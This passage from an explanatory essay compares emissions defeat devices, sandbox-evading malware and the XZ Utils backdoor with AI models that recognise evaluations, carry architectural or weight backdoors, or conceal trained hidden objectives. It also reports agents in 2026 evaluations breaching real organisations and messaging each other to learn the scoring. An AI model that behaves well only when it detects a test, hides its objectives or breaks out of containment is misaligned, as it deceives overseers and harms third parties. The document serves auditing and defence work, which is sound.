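The detector errs only by mistaking ordinary driving for a test, which suits the manufacturer because the car just runs cleanly for one trip and loses a little performance. The opposite error would make the car fail the test. General Motors used a cruder version of this rule in the early 1990s. At the time, laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the software in some Cadillacs classified any drive with the air conditioning on as not a test. The company paid an $11 million fine.

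Contag and colleagues then wrote a tool, CurveDiff, that searches firmware for the characteristic test-detection code, which looks up two curves at the same point in time and checks whether the distance lies between them. They chose static analysis partly because they couldn't easily run the firmware in an emulator. CurveDiff found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 firmware images spanning eight years. In at least 268 of the 406, the test detector could affect the recirculation of exhaust gas, an important way of reducing nitrogen oxides. CurveDiff confirmed that the detector changed the recirculation settings in 247 of those 268.

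Four of the firmware images, apparently released in December 2014, also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver has no reason to turn on a dynamometer. This check made the test detection more precise. By then CARB was already investigating why Volkswagen's cars behaved differently on the road.

### From a discrepancy to an explanation

The first evidence against Volkswagen came from two dynamic tests that disagreed. Neither would have been enough alone, since the cars appeared clean in the laboratory and their high emissions on the road could have been caused by a badly designed exhaust system. Analysts then used static analysis to explain the known difference, which was much easier than searching millions of lines of code for anything suspicious.

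A second discovery followed the same sequence. In February 2016, the German organisation Deutsche Umwelthilfe accused Fiat Chrysler of exceeding emission limits with the diesel Fiat 500X. Contag and colleagues examined the car's firmware and found a timer, but no trace of Volkswagen's curves. After 26 minutes and 40 seconds, roughly the length of a standard test, the software began cleaning the nitrogen oxide trap less often. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its cars could detect a bench test, and it had not acknowledged a defeat device when the paper appeared. CurveDiff could not have found this timer, because it recognises only devices that work like Volkswagen's. Like a virus signature, it is good at tracing a known method through hundreds of versions.

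Cars can emit more on the road than in the laboratory for reasons other than software that recognises tests, including equipment failure, poor maintenance and tampering by owners (IIASA, 2017). After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to an article from the University of Michigan, about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, by a factor of more than six on average. Many manufacturers openly reduced emission controls under some conditions and claimed a legal exemption for doing so. Regulators could therefore use the gap to decide what to investigate, but they had to know why the engine changed its behaviour to decide whether it was fraud.

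Regulators also changed the tests. Soon after the EPA's first notice to Volkswagen, CARB told car manufacturers that it would begin enhanced testing of diesel cars. In a letter of 2 November, CARB (2015) told Volkswagen that it had already screened an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with new tests in addition to the standard cycles. The ICCT has since published a seven-step procedure, summarised in its *VW defeat devices*, for finding suspicious changes in emission controls through vehicle tests alone. Less predictable tests make a stored list of test profiles less useful, though a manufacturer could still look for something that all laboratory tests have in common.

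### Malware that looks for the sandbox

Sandboxes resemble one another in many more ways than laboratories do. Most run on virtual machines, which imitate a computer in software. They usually have less memory than a real computer, few signs of a human user, and monitoring tools that slow some operations. Evasive malware checks for these features and does nothing harmful if it finds them.

Maffia, Nisi and colleagues ran more than 180,000 Windows programs to measure how common evasion is (*Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, 2021). Their tool recognised 53 publicly documented evasive techniques. It gave false answers to many of the checks that programs use to detect analysis, so that each program would keep running and reveal any further techniques.

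| Programs | Share using at least one evasive technique |
|---|---|
| Malware collected in 2016 | 32.0% |
| Malware collected in 2017 | 32.0% |
| Malware collected in 2018 | 29.8% |
| Malware collected in 2019 | 35.8% |
| Malware collected in 2020 | 40.4% |
| Malware from targeted attacks | 29.6% |
| Harmless programs | 8.4% |

These figures exclude the four most common "evasive" techniques. Maffia and colleagues ran a sample of programs twice, once with the false answers and once without. For those four techniques, about 92% of the programs behaved the same way both times. Ordinary software also checks the mouse pointer's position to open a menu there, or the number of processors to divide up its work. If the researchers had counted every such check as evasion, their totals would have been far too high. An auditor could similarly overcount evasion by including every remark a language model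 makes about tests.

The totals could also be too low, because the tool missed undocumented techniques. The comparison with harmless programs is rough, since about half of them failed to start, mostly because they lacked files that installation would have provided. A second long-term study, *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022), found a gentler trend, with a slight increase of 12% in evasive malware over ten years and large changes in the techniques.

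One of those changes helped defenders without any effort on their part. Maffia and colleagues found that checks for virtual machines became less common between 2016 and 2020, probably because companies had moved so many of their own servers onto virtual machines. Real targets had come to resemble the sandbox, so malware that refused to run on a virtual machine would have missed many of its intended victims.

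### Making the sandbox harder to recognise

One of the main defences against evasion is to run the program in several environments and compare the results, which is how the Volkswagen case began. A program that behaves differently between environments deserves a closer look, but one that recognises them all as sandboxes will look harmless in each. Another defence is to use real computers instead of virtual ones. This removes the signs of virtualisation, but makes it harder to analyse large numbers of programs and to install monitoring.

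The third answer is to hide the giveaways one by one, either by changing what the program can detect or by returning false results to its queries. Passing the first check is not always enough, since 11% of malware samples in Maffia and colleagues' study were still using evasive techniques in the last tenth of their run. The survey *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018) concluded that attackers could readily defeat such defences by finding a new giveaway. It recommended methods that explore a program's different paths, as MineSweeper does, because these work whatever the program checks for.

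Finding and removing a check by hand takes an expert a long time. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) describes ABLE, a system that uses language models to do this work. ABLE records the instructions that a program executed before it stopped early. A language model reads this record, looks for the check that made the program stop, and writes a rule that makes the sandbox skip it. ABLE corrects errors in the rule's format and runs the program again. If the program still stops early, ABLE gives the model a description of what went wrong, and the model tries again.

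On 334 real malware samples, ABLE got past the checks in 79% of cases, and 29.5% of these successes needed at least one round of correction. It also identified the malware's family 47% more often than existing analysis platforms. During the repeated runs, ABLE counted a bypass as successful if the rule took effect and the program ran further than before. A program can run further without reaching its harmful part, so the improvement in identifying families is perhaps the more convincing result.

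As with MineSweeper, skipping a check doesn't show whether the code after it would ever run in a real attack. One of Sui and colleagues' examples is a program that steals information but stops if a date written into it has passed. Skipping that check reveals what the program did before the date, but the date has now passed, so the program would no longer do any of this on a victim's computer.

### When a language model notices the test

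*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. It can arise without a manufacturer writing a hidden detector, because language models learn from text that includes much about AI evaluations, and test scenarios often have a recognisable style and an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave.

The simplest way to measure how well models recognise tests is to show a model a transcript and ask how likely it is that the conversation was a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model they tried, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored a ROC-AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for human judges. Several generations of models have followed, so the score is best read as a floor for current systems. But the question itself suggests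 the idea of a test, so a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the possibility otherwise.

Another method is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer and count how often it mentions a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. The figures do not show how much of the rise came from better recognition of tests and how much from a growing tendency to mention them. In either case, a test that passed as realistic at the start of training was less likely to do so at the end.

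Developers now report such remarks in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, Anthropic reported them in about 13% of the transcripts produced by an automated auditor. In early 2026, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research had declined to formally assess the model. Apollo had seen so many such remarks in preliminary tests that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The percentages depend heavily on the scenarios, so comparing figures from different developers would mean little.

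A model's remark about being tested matters only if its behaviour also changes. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, found causal evidence that it does. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more when it did not. The study's main result was that a new kind of training greatly reduced covert actions, but it could not rule out that part of the reduction came from models recognising the tests.

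Counting remarks also misses cases where a model recognises a test without writing that it has. If developers train models not to make such remarks, the count will fall even if the models recognise tests just as often. To find unwritten recognition, an auditor has to look at the model's activations.

### Changing what the model recognises

Linear probes can find signs in a model's activations that it recognises a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues trained probes that separated test prompts from deployment prompts using the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. A probe like this may respond to the style of test prompts even if the model doesn't use that information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers alter the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes, usually by *steering*,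 which means adding a chosen direction to the activations or subtracting it from them while the model runs.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues tested steering on a model whose true behaviour they knew. They trained the model on documents stating that it adds type hints to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. The documents also described a cue that always indicates an evaluation. Further training reinforced the habit until the model wrote type hints more often in settings that looked like tests. Steering then made it write code as it did in deployment, even when the cue was present. The researchers had calculated the steering direction from the original model, before it learned the habit, so an auditor could do the same with an earlier version of a suspect model.

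This experiment was a favourable case because the habit was harmless and the researchers had planted it. Anthropic tried a similar intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. When its researchers suppressed internal representations linked to evaluation awareness, misaligned behaviour became somewhat more frequent in some tests. The model's good results had evidently depended partly on its recognising the tests.

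Steering has the same weakness as skipping a check in malware: the altered model is in a state that may never occur in use. The direction that researchers subtract may also represent more than the idea of a test. If it includes some of the model's general caution, the model will misbehave more after steering for a reason unrelated to tests. Subtracting random directions of the same size shows whether any disturbance would have the same effect, but it cannot show that the chosen direction represents only evaluation awareness.

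### A list of giveaways, and a judgement about realism

Volkswagen's software recognised a test from a handful of measurements, and malware relies on a longer but still limited list of checks. Sui and colleagues ran a public collection of 228 checks against four major sandboxes, and only 17 got past at least one sandbox. A defender can address those 17 one by one, even if attackers later find others.

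A language model can instead recognise a test by judging whether the situation makes sense. It may notice that a company's emails all have the same tone, that the first file it opens contains a password, or that nobody in the scenario has any unrelated work to do. Fixing one of these flaws leaves the others. The auditor often has to invent a whole workplace, and any invented detail may be inconsistent with the rest. Language models can help make scenarios more realistic, but as models improve, the model under test also becomes better at judging whether a scenario is real.

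Some evidence of deployment is also hard to fake. Volkswagen's detector assumed the car was being tested until the car's movements ruled that out. A model with a hidden objective could likewise behave well until it had strong evidence that the situation was real. It would then pass tests that were merely plausible, and an auditor would have to fake that evidence to expose it. But the model would also behave well in much of ordinary use, where such evidence is missing.

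Virtual machines became a less useful sign of analysis as more real work moved onto them, and a similar change could help auditors of language models. Language models increasingly do real work as automated tasks in isolated environments with artificial-looking data. A model that avoided misbehaving in anything resembling a test would have fewer chances to misbehave. Nobody seems to have measured how far this change has gone.

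### Copying, rewinding and replaying

An auditor with a model's weights can copy the model, stop a conversation at any point, and restart it from any earlier point as often as needed. Thompson and colleagues, by contrast, could not restart a car from the exact state it was in halfway up a hill. Restarting works for a model because the weights and the text so far determine everything about the next step, apart from the random choice of token and small rounding differences between machines.

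This allows a much cleaner comparison than the one between laboratory and road. Suppose an auditor stops a simulated office task just before the model can delete a log file, and makes two copies of the conversation, one with an obviously invented company name and one with a believable name. If the model deletes the file in 2 of 200 continuations with the first name and in 30 of 200 with the second, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The conversations differ only in the name, whereas the two emissions tests differed in speed, temperature, hills and much else. The name might matter because it makes the scene look real or for some other reason, so it would be sensible to repeat the comparison with other details.

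Replaying real conversations can also reduce the need for invented test scenarios. A developer can take conversations from ordinary use, with the users' permission and without their personal details, remove the model's last answer and have a new model write it. The rest of the conversation really happened, so it contains none of the mistakes a writer might make when inventing one. OpenAI described a method of this kind in December 2025. The method works less well for agents, because the real files and websites have since changed and someone has to simulate how they would respond to the new model's actions. It also covers only situations that have already occurred.

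Model auditors can also hide their monitoring more easily than malware analysts can. Debuggers and other monitoring tools leave traces that malware can detect, such as small delays. A model has no comparable way to detect that its activations are being saved, because saving them does not change the text it receives or the numbers it computes. An agent that can read a clock might detect that its answers take longer, but an auditor can control the clock, or save only the text and recompute the activations later.

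As with the onion code, an auditor can have every value without knowing what the values mean. But the auditor can search a record of them again when someone finds a better probe, whereas Thompson and colleagues would have had to drive the routes again to measure another pollutant.

Replay and recording don't help with a trigger the auditor hasn't thought of. They are more useful for a model that recognises tests in general, because the auditor can then compare realistic and unrealistic versions of the same scene without knowing in advance what the model responds to.

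### When the test reaches the outside world

Making a test environment more realistic often conflicts with keeping the program under test contained. Malware analysts have long faced this problem, since malware may do nothing if it cannot reach its author's server, but may attack other people's computers if it can. For a language model agent, the most realistic environment has real websites and a working internet connection, and a missing connection can be a sign of a test.

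Several containment failures in 2026 showed that this is a practical risk. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They apparently did so mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in some cases as early as April.

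Evaluation awareness could make such accidents more likely. A model that mistakes a real network for part of an exercise may attack it as instructed. Volkswagen's detector was designed to err in this direction, treating real driving as a test, because the only result was cleaner exhaust. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the same error can damage systems whose owners never agreed to take part.

The incidents also interrupted testing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. An auditor who only inspects the weights runs none of these risks, and can examine a model before anyone trusts it enough to run it with an internet connection.

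## The XZ Utils backdoor and the files that carry a model

Inspecting a program without running it avoids this kind of accident, but an analyst learns little from a file that differs from the one users run. In 2024 an attacker used such a difference to hide a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools found on most Linux systems.

### A release that did not match its source

Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan won Collin's trust. Tan sent a harmless patch in October 2021, then sent more. In 2022 several correspondents, probably invented, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. Tan could change the code directly by the end of that year and published a release in March 2023.

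In February 2024 Tan added most of the backdoor to the public repository, scrambled inside compressed files that looked like test data. Compression libraries often include such files, and the project's documentation had long explained that many of them had no source code beyond the files themselves. Tan put the script that unpacked the hidden code only in the release archive, the packaged copy of the source that Linux distributions build from. When a distribution built XZ Utils, the script extracted the code and added it to the compression library.

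A reviewer who read the repository would have found test files that no test used, and nothing that unpacked them. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the script that unpacked them. But release archives normally contain build files that the repository lacks, so an extra one was not suspicious in itself.

Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote servers, to load this library. The backdoor let the attacker run commands on such a server without logging in, as Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues describe in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024).

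Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write in *Not In My Git Yard* that the attackers disabled the project's fuzzing. According to Cox, Tan switched off only one feature in Google's fuzzing builds, in July 2023. The backdoor later relied on that feature, but Cox thinks the change may have been innocent. Fuzzing would probably have missed the backdoor anyway. The script added the backdoor only when someone built a Debian or Red Hat package from the release archive, so a fuzzer testing a build from the repository could not have found it. Even in the finished library, the backdoor was behind a cryptographic check that random changes to an input would not pass.

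### Half a second

Andres Freund, a database developer, found the backdoor because remote logins on his Debian systems were using too much processor time. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Valgrind, a tool that checks a program's memory use as it runs, was also reporting errors in the library. Freund announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the release, in a mailing-list post titled *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

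When Freund started the login server by hand, the delay disappeared. Like evasive malware, the backdoor first checked how the server had been started and whether certain debugging tools were present. Freund worked out several of these conditions, then recorded which branches the processor took with the backdoor active and with it inactive. He used the point where the two records diverged to find the code to examine. The backdoor caused the delay by searching slowly through function names in memory to replace one of the functions, and a faster search would have been harder for him to notice.

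Other people had seen the errors from Valgrind's dynamic analysis weeks earlier. Tan, the attacker, was also the person responsible for explaining them, and responded with a false fix, then replaced the hidden files with a version meant to stop the errors.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

Freund compared one program in two conditions, while Lily, a tool built by Kokkonis and colleagues, compares a new version of a program with the previous one. Lily fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and records which kinds of request each input causes the program to make to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input causes a combination of kinds of request that never occurred in the new version's regression tests, and the old version responds to that input differently.

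| What Lily examined | Runs that detected a backdoor | Runs on clean code that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Single changes to the code | 90% | 0.2% |
| Whole releases | 83% | 4.3% |

Lily narrowed 1,407 lines of differences to seven in a release of the file server vsFTPd that real attackers had tampered with. False alarms would still burden a distribution. If one release in 1,000 contained a backdoor, about 98% of Lily's alarms on releases would be false at these rates. Kokkonis and colleagues did not test Lily on XZ Utils, and they list cryptographic checks, like the one in the XZ Utils backdoor, as one way to evade Lily.

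A static comparison doesn't require triggering the backdoor. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which language models summarised the differences between the compiled libraries of a clean XZ release and the compromised one. GPT-5 classified the changes as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified them as benign when it used its own summaries, but as malicious when it used GPT-5's. Both models were released more than a year after the attack became public, so their training data may have included reports of it. A test on a single known backdoor also doesn't measure false alarms.

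### Thompson's compiler and reproducible builds

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a more radical gap between source and program in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and is itself compiled by an earlier compiler. Thompson explained how to make a compiler add a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this change, so a second change made the compiler detect when it was compiling its own source and insert both changes again. The attacker could then restore the clean source. The altered compiler would still insert both changes into every compiler it built from that source, and no one could find them by reading the source.

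Part of the remedy is a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Developers have to remove accidental differences, such as compilation timestamps. Several people can then build the program independently and compare their files. If an attacker has tampered with one person's build machine, that person's file will not match the others.

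Reproducible builds alone would not have exposed the XZ backdoor, because everyone who built the same package from the release archive would have got the same compromised library. Someone also had to compare the archive with the repository, or build directly from the repository, as Arch Linux began to do for XZ the day before Freund's announcement. The repository's test files still contained the hidden code, but the repository did not include the script that unpacked it.

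Thompson's attack also survives if everyone uses the same altered compiler. David A. Wheeler developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. The intermediate compiler contains different machine code from the suspect one, but if the suspect does only what its source specifies, both should behave identically and therefore produce identical files from that source. A mismatch shows that something is wrong with the suspect compiler or the build. A match is good evidence that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same attack.

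### Model files that run code

These methods apply directly to AI models because developers distribute models as files, often with code. Many PyTorch models use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions to call functions as the file loads. A malicious file can therefore attack a computer before the model processes any input. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the weights and a description of them, so loading the file does not run code from it. Childress and colleagues report a similar danger in TensorFlow, whose export functions can place system commands in a saved model without changing its predictions.

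A safe format for the weights does not help if the model needs its provider's own code. Hugging Face's software makes users set an option before it runs such code. But users get used to setting it because models from companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce also require it, as Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*.

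A scanner can examine a pickle file without loading it by listing the functions that the file would call. A scanner that looks for functions known to be dangerous misses any that its developers did not think of, while one that permits only approved functions flags harmless models that use an unusual one. Virus scanners have long faced the same trade-off between missed threats and false alarms, and only tests on files whose contents are known can show how often a scanner makes each error.

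Published scanner counts are no substitute for such tests. According to a survey by Childress and colleagues, the security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These figures include neither a false-positive rate nor the share of alarms that were false. Childress and colleagues are also inconsistent about the alarms for backdoors in the models' structure. They call these alarms confirmed in one place but write elsewhere that no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the suspicious branches.

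Publishers can also sign a model. They compute a short fingerprint of its files and sign it with a secret key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. This reveals any change made after signing, but it does not show that the publisher is honest or that the files were clean when signed. In the XZ case, Anthony Liguori (2024) warned in a reply to Freund's post that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key and could have altered older releases too.

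### Backdoors in the computation graph

The architectural backdoors that Childress and colleagues surveyed are in a network's computation graph, the diagram of its operations, rather than in its weights. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). They connected the input image to a late layer of an image classifier. Fixed operations along this connection produce almost nothing for an ordinary image, but if the image contains a small checkerboard, they produce a number large enough to overwhelm the layer's normal values.

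Retraining cannot erase the connection because it has no learned weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues discarded all the weights of backdoored networks and retrained the networks from scratch to recognise celebrities. When the checkerboard was in the picture, accuracy still fell to the level of guessing. The same retraining completely removed two kinds of backdoor stored in the weights. However, the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the network gave, which would require a less symmetrical design.

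The features that make this backdoor durable also make it visible. It needs a path from the raw input to a late layer that avoids all learned weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with such a path. They also suggest calculating the range of values each component can produce, to find components whose output always stays within fixed limits.

If the developer has kept a description of the intended architecture, an auditor can compare the distributed graph with it, operation by operation. This would expose a branch added by a compromised conversion tool, the equivalent of the compromised compiler in Thompson's attack. The comparison would miss the branch if the attacker wrote the description or if a compilation step added the branch after the check.

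Static inspection of a graph can give a guarantee for some questions. Providers usually process several users' requests together in a batch. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes backdoors that let one user read or change another's results. A static tool can trace which inputs each output could depend on, much as taint analysis follows untrusted data through a program. Childress and colleagues credit this work with finding 269 real models that leaked information between requests. These leaks did not require an attacker, because they came from a misused standard operation that shared information across the batch. Static inspection can rule out such leaks because they depend only on how the graph is connected, whereas a hidden objective depends on the weights.

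### A detector that watches the layers

Briglia and colleagues put an architectural backdoor in models that process both images and text. When a chosen word or character appears in the prompt, the added code shifts the activations at one layer in a fixed direction, which can make the model refuse a harmless question. The researchers then asked 14 machine-learning practitioners to compare clean and backdoored versions of the code for two models.

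None of the 14 reviewers raised a security concern at first. Eight preferred the backdoored version of one model, and ten preferred the backdoored version of the other. After a warning that there might be a backdoor, one reviewer found it in one of the two models. The reviewers had only five more minutes to look, but they were shown only the relevant files, whereas a real auditor would have to search a whole repository. The added code reads the raw input tokens at a middle layer, so an automatic check for that kind of connection might have done better than the reviewers.

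Briglia and colleagues' own defence is a form of instrumented execution. It measures the similarity between activations at successive layers and learns the usual pattern from clean inputs alone. The backdoor causes a sudden shift that disturbs this pattern. On BLIP, an image-search model, the detector caught 92.4% of 1,500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. On Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. It also identified the trigger word as the main cause in 499 of the 500 cases, which gives an auditor a specific word to test.

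At the lower of these rates, a service with a million clean requests a day would get 26,000 false alarms. The trigger for Qwen3-VL was the ordinary word "image", and the clean prompts used to measure false alarms did not contain it. Running the triggered prompts through an unaltered copy of the model would show whether the detector was responding only to the backdoor or partly to the word. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also spread the shift over several layers. Like the earlier probes for backdoored language models, the detector can find the backdoor only when someone enters the trigger.

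### Weights without a source

An auditor can compare a compiled program with its source, and a model's computation graph with its intended design. But backdoors planted in the weights, like those in the TrojAI models, leave the graph unchanged, and the weights have no readable source to compare them with. The nearest equivalent is the training data and code, plus a record of the training run, including its settings, data order and random numbers. An auditor who has all of this could in principle retrain the model and compare the results, as in a reproducible build.

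The weights rarely match exactly, even when the auditor uses the same random numbers, because computers round the results of arithmetic. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds each 0.4 to 100 in turn, it rounds the result back to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the order of addition can change with the hardware, the software version or the timing. Each training step builds on the last, so tiny differences grow over thousands of steps. Developers can force a fixed order on identical equipment, but this usually slows training, and the auditor would still have to pay to repeat the whole run.

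Two training runs without tampering can produce models that perform equally well but have different weights throughout. A mismatch in weights therefore does not show tampering, whereas a mismatch in a reproducible build would. Comparing the weights would not distinguish a planted backdoor from the other differences.

Checking short stretches of the training run is more practical. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and commits to each saved copy by publishing its fingerprint at the time. The auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the result is close enough to the second copy. If the developer had tampered with 5% of the intervals, a random sample of 100 would include at least one altered interval more than 99% of the time. If the tampering affected one interval in 10,000, the chance would be only about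 1%. The auditor has to allow for rounding differences, and an attacker could try to keep each alteration within that allowance.

Childress and colleagues describe a related method in which several independent cloud providers run the same training and compare the copies of the model they save during it. This multiplies the cost, so they suggest using smaller models for some of the checks. A cryptographic proof would let the auditor verify the run without repeating it, but Goldwasser and colleagues noted that producing one takes considerably more work than the training.

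Even a perfect proof shows only that the weights came from the stated data and code. If an attacker has poisoned the data, a correct training run will still reproduce the backdoor, just as a correct build from the XZ archive did. The auditor can at least search the data for the poisoned examples. A hidden objective may have no such examples, because it can result from many ordinary texts and rewards that nobody would flag individually. But if the auditor already suspects a particular behaviour, the saved copies of the model can show when in training it first appeared, and so which part of the data to read.

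## Blind audits of language models with hidden objectives

An auditor can also search training data without suspecting any particular behaviour. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by training a model with a hidden objective and asking four teams of researchers to find it. The audit was blind because the teams did not know how their colleagues had trained the model. As in TrojAI, the organisers knew the right answer and could grade the results. But this model had no single trigger to search for, and its objective affected its responses to many ordinary requests.

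### An objective built from 52 invented errors

Developers train chatbots partly with a *reward model*, a second network that imitates human judgement and scores the chatbot's answers. A chatbot that learned to exploit the reward model's errors would get high scores without being helpful. In the experiment that Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes, Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately built such a model:

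1. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make. One was giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even an omelette.
2. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that presented these errors as facts about reward models.
3. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors.
4. They also trained it never to give the reason for its odd answers, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

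The finished model also exploited the other five errors and new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. The only link between chocolate omelettes and the other behaviours is the claim that they all earn high scores. The researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, because 47 separate habits would not have carried over to new errors.

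### Three teams with the data and one without

The teams first investigated freely. The organisers then told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to identify its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams answered correctly. In the best of these teams, a single researcher found the decisive evidence in 90 minutes.

That evidence was the documents about reward models, a very small part of the training data. Once a team had found these documents, it could read the full list of errors in them or ask the model for everything it had learned about reward models. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed. The teams' access to the model also varied, so four results cannot isolate the effect of the data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams, and points out that a real model may have no small set of documents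 that explains what is wrong with it.

The teams found many oddities and a few strong hints through behavioural testing. The model put chocolate in sushi and said it added depth of flavour. When auditors asked it to rate its own sycophancy, it answered 8.5 out of 10. Some auditors used *prefilling*, writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. When they started the answer with what looked like private notes about things not to mention, the model sometimes mentioned reward models.

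Another technique was to have the model write both the user's and the assistant's sides of a conversation. Its training against admissions covered only what it wrote as the assistant. When writing as the user, it eventually produced a question that directly raised the reward-model explanation.

### What sparse autoencoders added

The best team used a sparse autoencoder, which tries to recover the overlapping directions in which a network stores features. It approximates each list of activations *a* as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

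a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a direction, and each fᵢ is a number that specifies how active that feature is. Researchers train the autoencoder on a great many activations to minimise

|a − (f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ)|² + λ · (|f₁| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises the use of many features at once, so most of the fᵢ end up at zero. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and guessing what it represents. The method relies on features being directions, so it would not decode the onion code of the small recurrent networks.

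Using a sparse autoencoder is a form of instrumented execution, so the auditor has to choose an input. The best team used sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the features that activated. One of these features was also highly active on the training documents about errors in reward models, which led the team to those documents.

Once the auditors could search the data, they did not need the internal tool to find the decisive documents. The tool had seemed to extract information that the model withheld, but the team's sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving badly. The researchers therefore tried the same sentence in an ordinary *semantic search*, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning, and it was just as effective.

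The autoencoder was more useful for explaining a particular answer. A semantic search for the chocolate omelette finds only other recipes, but some of the features active while the model writes that recipe are about reward-model errors. Switching them on and off changed whether chocolate appeared in the recipe, which is evidence that they cause the behaviour. But the people who ran this test already knew the hidden objective, so it doesn't show that a blind auditor would have picked those features out from the ones about cooking.

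### Agents as auditors

Human teams can attempt an audit like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but language-model agents can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for three agents. The first, an investigator with chat, data-search and interpretability tools, solved the reward-model audit in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

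Anthropic reports that semantic search and interpretability tools were both key to the agent's successes. In one example, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested and confirmed this. The company had used the reward-model audit while developing the agent, so the 42% figure may overstate how well the agent would do on an unfamiliar model.

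The other two agents tested behaviour. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher specified, and 88% of its attempts distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

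Testing auditing tools on a single model with a hidden objective can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, need a particular context.

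Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training models on either example conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour, using one of two methods, which gave four versions for each behaviour. The weaker method had the model imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised revealing answers. Before the training to conceal, models trained on documents stated their hidden behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations did so for about 9%. The researchers reported that, in the first version of the benchmark, the stronger method reduced both figures to 2% or less.

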